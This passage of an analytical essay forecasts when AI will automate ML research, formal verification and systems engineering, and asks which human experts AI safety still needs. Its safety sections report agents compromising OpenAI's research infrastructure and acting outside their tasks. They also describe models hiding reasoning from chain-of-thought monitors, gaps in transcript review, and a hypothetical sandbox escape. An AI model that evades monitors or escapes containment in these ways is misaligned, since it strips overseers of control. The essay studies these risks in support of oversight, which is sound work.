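Differences between fields may also reflect where companies have invested. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR had only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, most of them cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, and that OpenAI has said it trains its coding models for such skills. If investment explains the differences, they will last only until companies turn to the next field. But companies favour checkable fields partly because training works well there, so it is hard to separate the effects of investment and checkability. It would help to examine a checkable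 field that companies had neglected and an uncheckable one in which they had invested heavily. Formal verification was arguably close to being a neglected checkable field. In early 2026 two leading models couldn't prove a single theorem from the seL4 project, but by October agents had proved all of xv6.

Growth rates are probably the best test of whether the differences are lags. If they are, the gap in months between checkable and uncheckable work should stay the same. Doubling times suit this comparison because they are much more robust than the horizons themselves, as ErnestScribbler found. The comparison will take time, though, because if checkable work doubled every 3.6 months and uncheckable work every seven, the ratio between their horizons would grow by a factor of only 1.3 in three months, which noise could easily hide.

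Using language models as judges could settle part of the question sooner. METR asked in 2025 how well they could stand in for automatic scoring on subjective work such as documentation. A lab could train a model to score well with such a judge, then have people rate its work from before and after training without knowing which version wrote it. Checkability would no longer be much of a barrier if the human ratings rose along with the judge's, but if only the judge's scores rose, the model would have learned the judge's weaknesses.

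To test the effect of unwritten information, researchers could run a different experiment, giving an agent the same incidents twice, once with the usual logs and once with added notes on everything the responsible team knows. If the notes removed most of the failures, better record-keeping would help more than a better model. If they made little difference, the agent would be missing a skill that general progress in AI might supply.

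For now, OpenAI's company records are the closest thing to a test of growth rates. Between March and October, the 50% horizon implied by its figures doubled about every five months, compared with METR's 3.6 months. At those rates, work inside the company would fall about three months further behind each year. This slow drift may not be real, since researchers delegated harder work as the year went on. The nearly flat 80% horizon is harder to reconcile with the view that the differences are only lags, but it is also less certain.

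## When each field might be automated, and what could hold back the whole

Anyone willing to assume that time horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate can turn a field's complexity ceiling into a date. If `C` is the ceiling in hours, `H` is the models' current horizon and `D` is the doubling time, the time left is

`T = D × log₂(C / H)`

In METR's November figures, the horizon `H` is 27 hours and the doubling time `D` is 3.6 months. A work-month of 167 hours is about 6.2 times the current horizon, or 2.6 doublings, so models would reach it in about nine months. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 74 times the horizon, or 6.2 doublings, so models would reach it in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

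`H` and `D` are uncertain, so the table shows the months from late 2026 under four sets of assumptions. The last column uses the shorter horizon and slower growth implied by OpenAI's records of its own researchers' tasks.

| Ceiling | 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 2.7 hours, every 3.6 months | 27 hours, every 7 months | 2¼ hours, every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 9 | 21 | 18 | 31 |
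| Six months (1,000 hours) | 19 | 31 | 36 | 44 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 22 | 34 | 43 | 49 |

The horizon might be ten times shorter on real work, but that would add only about 12 months to every row. A longer doubling time increases each estimate in proportion. If it is seven months instead of 3.6, models reach a work-month nine months later and a work-year 21 months later. The growth rate therefore matters more than the current horizon for a field with a distant ceiling.

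### What the formula leaves out

The 27-hour figure is for tasks that models complete half the time. On GPT-5's success curve, the 80% horizon is about 2.5 doublings below the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about eight doublings below it. If newer models' curves have the same shape, requiring 80% success adds about nine months to any projected date, and requiring 99% adds about 29 months.

A stricter reliability requirement can delay a field's automation even when its tasks are shorter. If the hardest indivisible work in machine-learning research takes six months and a 50% success rate is enough, models would be able to do it in about 19 months, by mid-2028. The 50% threshold is generous, since some failures use up a full-scale training run. If moving a live service to new storage divides into pieces of at most a month, each of which has to succeed 99% of the time, models would need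 about 38 months, until early 2030, even though the longest piece is one-sixth as long. Even if that piece took only a week, systems engineering would be automated a year later than machine-learning research.

In formal verification, agents can already write the proof of an entire kernel, so there is little left to forecast about proof writing. We can't use the formula to predict when the rest of the field will be automated, because nobody has measured a time horizon for writing specifications. We also can't use it for choosing research questions, because METR's 27-hour time horizon comes from tasks with checkable answers.

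Forecasters also have to guess how capable an AI must be to automate a field. The AI Futures Project has tried to forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon required for this from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he had adopted. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the weaknesses of this horizon-based method "huge", partly because it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is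 how many times faster AI makes engineers. They track the uplift minus one, so an AI that gives no help scores zero.

The doubling time may also change. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that many people expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because a model that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, models would reach a work-year in 17 months instead of 22. The doubling times would then never total more than 36 months, so the horizon would pass any ceiling within three years. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, a work-year would take 29 months.

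Past data give some evidence of a changing trend. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of its four capability measures, and it attributes this to reasoning models. If that is right, the acceleration may have been a one-time gain from a new way of training, and another may not follow.

Companies can also be slow to use what models can do. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) estimate that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, and examine whether customers are building their own software instead of buying it. Public software creation rose sharply from early 2025, but purchased software's share of US investment still grew. In one survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one purchase because it could build the software with coding agents. Building a first version is only part of the cost, since somebody still has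 to test and maintain the software and deal with its failures.

### When only part of the work gets faster

Models may reach the ceiling on most of a field's tasks and still leave a few to people. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described what happens when only part of a process speeds up. If a share `p` of the work becomes `s` times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

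`1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)`

If agents do 75% of a project ten times faster, that part shrinks to 7.5% of the original time. The other quarter takes as long as before, so the whole project takes 32.5% of the original time, which makes it about three times faster. Even if agents did their part instantly, the project would be only four times faster.

The share of work that automation would not speed up differs greatly between fields. The seL4 project took 20 person-years of proof and two of design and coding, so instant proofs would have made the whole project about 11 times faster. An hour-long outage might consist of 40 minutes of diagnosis and 20 minutes of waiting for the owner of a job to approve stopping it, so an agent that diagnosed the fault instantly would make the repair only three times faster.

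Amdahl's formula assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but people with faster tools often change what they do. In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, pointed out that people who get a faster computer tend to run bigger problems on it. In the 75% example, a team that still spent three-quarters of its week on the faster work would get through 7.75 times as much work in total, though the extra output might not be useful.

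*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality.

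Kwa (2026), of METR, tried to estimate how much the extra code increases research output. In every economic model Kwa considered, coding agents alone give researchers at least a twofold gain if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. As a rough check, suppose code and all other research work matter equally and can partly replace each other. Eight times the code then gives about 2.8 times the research (the square root of eight).

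Teams can sometimes rearrange work to avoid its slow part, for example by deciding before an outage which jobs an agent may stop, or by using old logs to skip ablation runs that are unlikely to be informative. But rearranging work can't remove a 90-day wait to see whether customers leave, or the final full-scale run that tests a new method.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether such delays already hold back AI research comes from inside Anthropic. Most public information about AI comes from the companies that build it, as Chan and Huamani (2026) note in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data, and METR published its findings on 5 November 2026.

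The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models. They compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

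| What METR compared | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier pace, making nearly two years of progress in one. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from changing the assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

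Most of the team concluded, partly from evidence beyond the benchmarks, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they said that 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't surprise them. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest that Anthropic made a single jump and then returned to its old pace, but that the unreleased internal models rule this out.

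METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. The AI Futures Project estimated from these figures that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is one plus 80% of the extra 0.9. Much of this speed-up comes from AI helping people. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it might.

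METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but outsiders can't check this finding. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redactions cover details of bottlenecks, estimates of algorithmic progress and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

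The estimate has consequences for Anthropic's safety rules. Its policy sets a threshold that is crossed when overall progress reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI had not yet doubled its pace. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has since crossed the main threshold as well.

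### Whether computing power will hold research back

Brinsa describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji to estimate how much the company's best internal model sped up their work. The average estimate in October was about twelvefold, though METR gave the polls very little weight. A twelvefold gain in labour could still produce only a twofold gain in progress, because labour is only one of the inputs.

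Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, and faster researchers speed up only the algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of past gains, they must advance three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. In Cotra's square-root formula, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and estimates that the labour gain now needed may be about tenfold, close to what the staff reported.

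Amdahl's law fits the same figures but gives a very different forecast. If a twelvefold gain in labour doubled the pace, labour was the limiting step for about 55% of the process, and even infinitely fast labour could raise the pace to only 2.2 times its old level. If labour became 50 times as productive, Cotra's formula would put progress at about four times its old pace, assuming algorithms supply half of that progress, while Amdahl's law would put it at just over twice. It isn't yet possible to tell from METR's figures which model is closer to the truth.

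In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, identifies which views the evidence rules out. He describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort and so produces more capable AI. With a fixed supply of chips, the loop speeds up by itself only if every link is strong enough.

Davidson now thinks that better AI adds much more research labour than he expected, since a moderate rise in capability produced a large rise in labour. He also thinks that total research effort produces slightly more progress than he had believed, because part of the recent speed-up came from AI progress getting easier, as it did when labs began to use more reinforcement learning.

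Computing power matters most in how labour translates into total effort. On the strictest view, the slowest-growing input limits the pace, so extra labour should have made little difference, because growth in compute hasn't accelerated. A doubling of the pace rules out that view, but computing power may still become the limit later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. If experiments take up a fixed share of the process, they limit the pace only a little while labour is slow, but a great deal once it is fast.

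Some algorithms may also work only at large scale. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (Forethought, 2026) discusses the transformer and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the model for each word) as examples. Both help only in large models. An automated researcher limited to small experiments could test such an idea, see no gain and discard it. Ten thousand such researchers would make the same mistake, so each experiment would need more computing power. Davidson counts METR's failure to find a bottleneck as evidence against this worry, but METR studied a company whose computing power was still growing.

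Davidson concludes that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but that the resulting feedback loop may or may not speed up by itself. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

### Why forecasters reach different dates

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts the most after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

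| What they extrapolated | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Models' research judgment, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's tasks at each automation level | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

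These dates agree more closely than independent estimates would, because most of them rest on the same few figures from Anthropic. The February date deserves the least weight, because it comes from a model that performed badly. Even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November, and its authors haven't settled on an explanation. Keeping only the runs that got this one number right doesn't repair the model.

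Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects automation to take much longer. In April 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years for fully automating remote work. By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Erdil and Kokotajlo. Erdil puts the chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In such a singularity, a feedback loop would improve AI's use of a fixed supply of chips and data by many orders of magnitude, until it produced something like ten years of progress in six months.

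Both accept that AI is improving quickly. Erdil expects models to beat any game on the Steam store by the end of 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. They disagree about how far the loop can run without more chips and more real-world data, and a measured doubling of the pace is only weak evidence about that.

People also disagree about how much of AI research a program can score. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that the field has plenty of good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. A commenter, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is defining a measure that models can't game. Patel answers that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once, as when the transformer, designed for translation, turned out to be good at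 generating images. That makes a bad measure easier to spot, but someone still has to choose which measures to trust when they conflict.

Toner and colleagues anticipated this kind of stalemate after their July 2025 workshop. Participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress towards highly automated AI research and the other expecting slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warned that new data might not settle the disagreement, because each camp assumed something different about how AI research works. METR's assessment has not settled it. The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward by a year or more in response, Davidson became moderately more confident that the loop would speed up, and Erdil still considers the evidence insufficient.

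The date when machine-learning research is automated also affects the other two fields. If AI takes over that research and progress becomes two to three times faster, as Davidson expects, a field that is two years behind at today's pace would be eight to 12 months behind. Better models would write better specifications and diagnose outages faster, but an agent would still need permission to read the card company's records, and the finance team would still have to decide how it wants its payments sorted.

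## Which human experts safety still depends on

Experts in all three fields are giving agents the work that used to take most of their time, but some of the work they keep has large consequences even though it takes little time. One way to identify it is to ask what would fail if nobody competent held a given role, and how anyone would find out.

| Role | What fails if nobody competent holds it | How people would find out |
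|---|---|---|
| Writing and auditing specifications | Proofs pass but leave out something that matters | When the missing thing goes wrong |
| Securing infrastructure and stopping systems | Agents get past their restrictions, or nobody knows what to switch off | From the damage |
| Designing evaluations and judging evidence of safety | A company trusts a model because it passed weak tests | From the model's behaviour after release |
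| Reviewing agents' work | Mistakes and misbehaviour accumulate | From outages, or not at all |

When an agent writes broken code, a test usually fails and somebody steps in the same day. The failures in the table give no such signal, so a company could leave these roles empty, or fill them with people who approve everything, and notice nothing wrong for months.

### Specifications and containment

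Suppose a company wants a proof that an agent can't get out of its sandbox. An engineer specifies that the agent's program never writes a file outside one folder, agents prove it, and the proof assistant accepts the proof. The specification doesn't cover reading files, and the agent later finds a password in a settings file and uses it to log in to another machine. The theorem is still true because the program wrote nothing outside its folder.

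To catch the omission, an auditor must be able to read the formal statement and know how intruders move from one machine to the next. The auditor should be someone other than the author, since a person who forgot about passwords while writing the specification will probably forget them again while checking it. When proofs are easier to produce, auditors have more work, because somebody has to read the statement that comes with each new proof.

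Events at OpenAI in 2026 showed that infrastructure engineering is safety work. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that runs its training code in isolated containers, then restored it with significant new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release while it hardened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

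Doing this takes people who know which service to stop, what else will stop with it, and how to bring it back without reopening the hole. They also have to be quick, because if 1,000 agents each take an action every five seconds, the agents will take 240,000 more actions during a 20-minute search for the right switch.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes an incident in which agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions well outside their task. OpenAI could not rely on training alone to keep the agents within bounds. A firewall blocks a connection whether or not the agent has learned the rule, if an engineer has configured it correctly.

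Some effects of a restriction are visible only to people who watch the whole system. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and confined it to higher-security environments. Over the next week, the computing power that Astra-class models used in reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Other models' use rose enough to make up about 85% of the drop, so the restriction mostly moved the work elsewhere and did little to slow training overall.

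Agents can do some of this engineering, and OpenAI's staff already praise their troubleshooting. But an agent that maintains a sandbox may be maintaining the limits on its own successors. A change that opens a hole in the sandbox can look routine, so the person who approves changes has to be able to recognize it.

### Judging whether a model is safe

Evaluators decide what a company may conclude from its tests, and a test can become less reliable even if its results don't change. OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. It tries not to train on that reasoning directly, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages.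 Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous habit. If monitoring would expose the habit 95% of the time, a clean record lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If monitoring would expose it only half the time, the same record lowers the chance to just over 5%. Somebody has to judge how likely monitoring is to expose the habit, because clean transcripts alone aren't enough to determine that. Models are not yet much help here, since METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

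Independent evaluators sometimes interpret a company's evidence differently than the company does. Because Anthropic had shared internal data, METR was able to question whether Anthropic's July models were still below the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. They would have access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, verify its safety practices and report incidents. The plan will work only if enough people outside the companies can do the job.

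### How much of the agents' work people see

Anthropic has also published figures on how it oversees its agents. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site, describes two automatic monitors. One checks each action before the agent takes it. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. The other reads transcripts of what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 a week for further checks. Only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

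If a reviewer needs half an hour per transcript, reading 50 a week takes 25 hours, less than one full-time job. Reading all 100,000 would take 50,000 hours a week, or about 1,250 people. No company is likely to hire that many, so how many serious problems reviewers find depends almost entirely on how well the monitor ranks the transcripts. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 show something seriously wrong. If the ranking were no better than chance, reviewers would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one. If it reliably placed all 20 in the top 100, they would see about ten.

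Fifty reviews a week may therefore be plenty or nearly useless, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which. Anthropic could find out by planting transcripts in which an agent misbehaves and counting how many reach a person. Transcripts that the monitor never flags are harder to check. If reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand was bad. Reading that sample would take one person about nine months, and ten million unflagged transcripts could still include nearly 10,000 bad ones.

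The amount of work to oversee is growing much faster than the staff. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents' total running time overtook human working time only in June. By mid-August, agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human one, and the ratio has risen since. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of six to one there by August, counting only interactive agents. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now spend time on what the paper calls "meta-work", such as building tools that show what their agents are doing.

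The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. It is somewhat reassuring that people still review the code, but a company in a race most wants to shorten the step that slows it down. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce fewer outputs that people can follow and to leave less time to review them. They also expect competition to push companies this way even if the companies dislike the result.

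Companies are adding people as well. In November, OpenAI reported that human effort on safety and alignment was growing faster than in any other area of its research. This is encouraging, but a growth rate doesn't show the size of the effort. A team that grows from 20 people to 40 has doubled, but it has added only a tenth as many people as a team that grows from 400 to 600.

Anthropic instead reports that in one week of July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety research, or about 12% counting only research done by AI. The company calls these figures conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capabilities. It also notes that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model. A low share of computing is therefore weak evidence of neglect. The number of people who can judge the results probably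 limits safety research more than computing does.

### Whether safety research will fall behind

One danger of uneven automation is that the work of making models stronger may speed up before the work of understanding them does. Training tends to improve easily measured abilities first, as Pachocki also observes. A team that wants a model to train faster can give agents a score to improve and let them work overnight, but no such score exists for whether the model will behave the same way when it believes nobody is watching.

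Suppose a company finishes a new model every 20 weeks, and its evaluators need 10 weeks to test one properly. If development speed doubles, the evaluators have no spare time. If it triples, a model arrives every 6.7 weeks, and each one adds more than three weeks to the queue. The company then has to hire evaluators, shorten the tests or wait. Pachocki expects general progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

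There is no good public data on whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. Partly to find out, Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them.

There is a good case that automation will help safety just as much. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. Pachocki adds that past safety methods grew out of general progress. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only once models reasoned in text. More capable models could also find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before other AI systems exploit them. Pachocki considers this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though not for racing ahead at any cost.

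Agents have already done well on one real safety problem. Gaugr, a blog, summarises an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The result is a share of the distance between a baseline and a ceiling:

`share recovered = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)`

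In experiments of this kind, the ceiling is usually the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the baseline were 60 points and the ceiling 80, recovering 23% of the gap would mean scoring 64.6, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked far longer than the two researchers, who would put in about 80 hours between them in a normal week, but they cost about $22.50 an hour, much less than a researcher.

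The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the results. The scoring requires correct answers, which someone supervising a system that knows more than any person won't have. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can speed up safety research once somebody has found a way to measure progress numerically, which makes the people who can do that more valuable.

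### Proofs about AI systems

Easier proofs could make more ambitious safety guarantees possible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes that developers of powerful AI should give mathematical guarantees about its behaviour. The approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

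For an agent that manages the online shop's database, the world model would describe the 200 connections, the jobs that use them, and what happens to unsaved payments when a job stops. The specification could require that no payment disappears between the queue and the finance ledger. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of actions available to the agent can lose a payment. An agent with this guarantee couldn't have killed the reporting job halfway through a batch.

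In 2024, an obvious objection to this plan was how much work proofs took. Agents have since written the proof of an entire kernel in 102 days, so that objection is much weaker. The harder objection is that nobody can yet specify harm as exactly as a property like "no payment disappears." A definition limited to death and injury would permit fraud, while one that included any increase in anyone's risk would forbid almost every action, including sending a delivery van. The world model is just as difficult, because there is no mathematical description of how millions of people will react to what an AI tells them.

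A guarantee is only as strong as these two descriptions:

`P(harm) ≤ P(the descriptions miss something that leads to harm) + P(violation within the descriptions)`

Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a violation is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the descriptions have missed a way to cause harm. The overall limit on the chance of harm is then about 1%, and only better descriptions would lower it.

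Developers can still use the method without defining all harm. They can specify which machines an agent may connect to, which files it may read and who can stop it, then prove that the software enforces those limits. This would improve on ordinary sandboxes, but it would also rely on the specification writers and infrastructure engineers discussed above, because someone has to know which limits matter. For example, the proof about the xv6 kernel doesn't rule out information leaks between processes, which anyone using the kernel to contain an agent would need to prevent.

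### Where new experts come from

People learn to supervise this work mostly by doing it for years, and agents are now taking over the tasks that beginners once learned from. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic that tested how AI assistance affects learning. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers learned Trio, a Python library new to all of them, which is used to write programs that handle several operations at once. Some engineers had an AI assistant and others did not. Everyone completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz that included debugging.

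PPC Land reports that those who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others. The AI group finished slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shen and Tamkin found that AI use weakened conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, the skills most needed to review an agent's code.

How engineers used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the trial randomised only whether engineers used AI. They chose how to use it, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. The trial also covered only one library and tested people soon after they first used it, so it can't show whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have.

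Companies are hiring fewer beginners relative to experienced staff. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior jobs made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring as agents worked more hours, and that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment than on technical knowledge and implementation. This makes sense for one company, which can hire people who developed their judgment elsewhere, but if every company does it, there will eventually be fewer such people to hire.

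Mathematics, which trains many of the people who can read a formal specification, may be close to that point. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, mostly in the United States, for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). Of these, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October, so their views may have changed again since.

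Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. It spread through department email lists, group chats and word of mouth, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, based on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians around August, found many optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future. They ranged from incoming students to prominent professors, some of whom have secure jobs.

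The survey's comments show how beginners could lose work to AI. One respondent got a research project, a mentor and a first paper because an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations, which AI could now do easily. Another pointed out that a university could choose between 2,000 worth of tokens for a professor and a postdoc grant of 40,000 a year. A department that always takes the cheaper option will get its calculations done but won't train new researchers.

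People who leave academic mathematics may still be part of the supply of experts. One respondent was considering a move into AI safety, and a mathematician who leaves to audit specifications may do more for safety than one who stays to prove theorems.

Whether a shortage of experts would matter depends on how soon AI can replace them. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish in about 2032. If AI outperforms the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the experts who matter are already trained. If full automation comes around 2040, as Ege Erdil thinks, today's students could be needed for years. Training too many experts would waste money and some of their time, but training too few seems worse because the gaps would take at least five years to fill.

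### Practice or AI checkers

A company could instead let AI systems do the checking. They can read every transcript, which people can't, and they don't get tired. A proof assistant already checks finished proofs far more reliably than a human reader does, and keeping people in practice at proving lemmas by hand would add little to safety.

AI checkers elsewhere may make the same mistakes as the agents they check. Toner and colleagues describe how widely AI researchers use language models to grade other models' output, including in safety training. A model can therefore acquire a blind spot in training that goes unnoticed when a similar model reviews its work.

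Suppose one AI checker catches 90% of errors. If a second checker's misses were unrelated to the first's, the two together would catch 99%. But if every model in the same family misses the same 5% of errors, two checkers catch just under 95%, and adding more can't raise the total above 95%. An engineer who catches half of that last 5% brings the total to 97.5%, while one who is out of practice and catches a tenth of it brings the total to 95.5%. The engineer's value depends on making different mistakes from the models and being skilled enough to notice theirs.

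Engineers who keep their skills up by handling real incidents without agents can make customers wait longer. If a company has 100 incidents a month and its engineers handle 20 of them this way, taking an hour each instead of ten minutes, customers wait nearly 17 more hours a month in total. Simulated outages would give engineers similar practice without delaying repairs for customers, although simulated faults tend to be tidier than real ones. People who write specifications can practise by looking for useless programs that satisfy a specification.

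Transcript reviewers who see only the 50 most alarming cases each week will lose their sense of what is normal. Mixing random and planted transcripts into their queue would show them ordinary work and measure how well they review. If they caught no more of the planted ones than the AI checkers did, the company would know that its human review was a formality and could retrain or reassign the reviewers. For now, it is probably best to let AI checkers handle the volume and regularly test the people on what the checkers miss.

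Etingof (2026), an MIT mathematician, advises students to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI, and to check any AI output they put in a paper. A respondent to the mathematicians' survey suggested that journals enforce something similar by refusing a paper unless its author can submit a video lecture explaining it. A company could require an engineer who approves an agent's change to a sandbox to explain, before the change goes live and without the agent's help, what it does and what it would let an agent reach.
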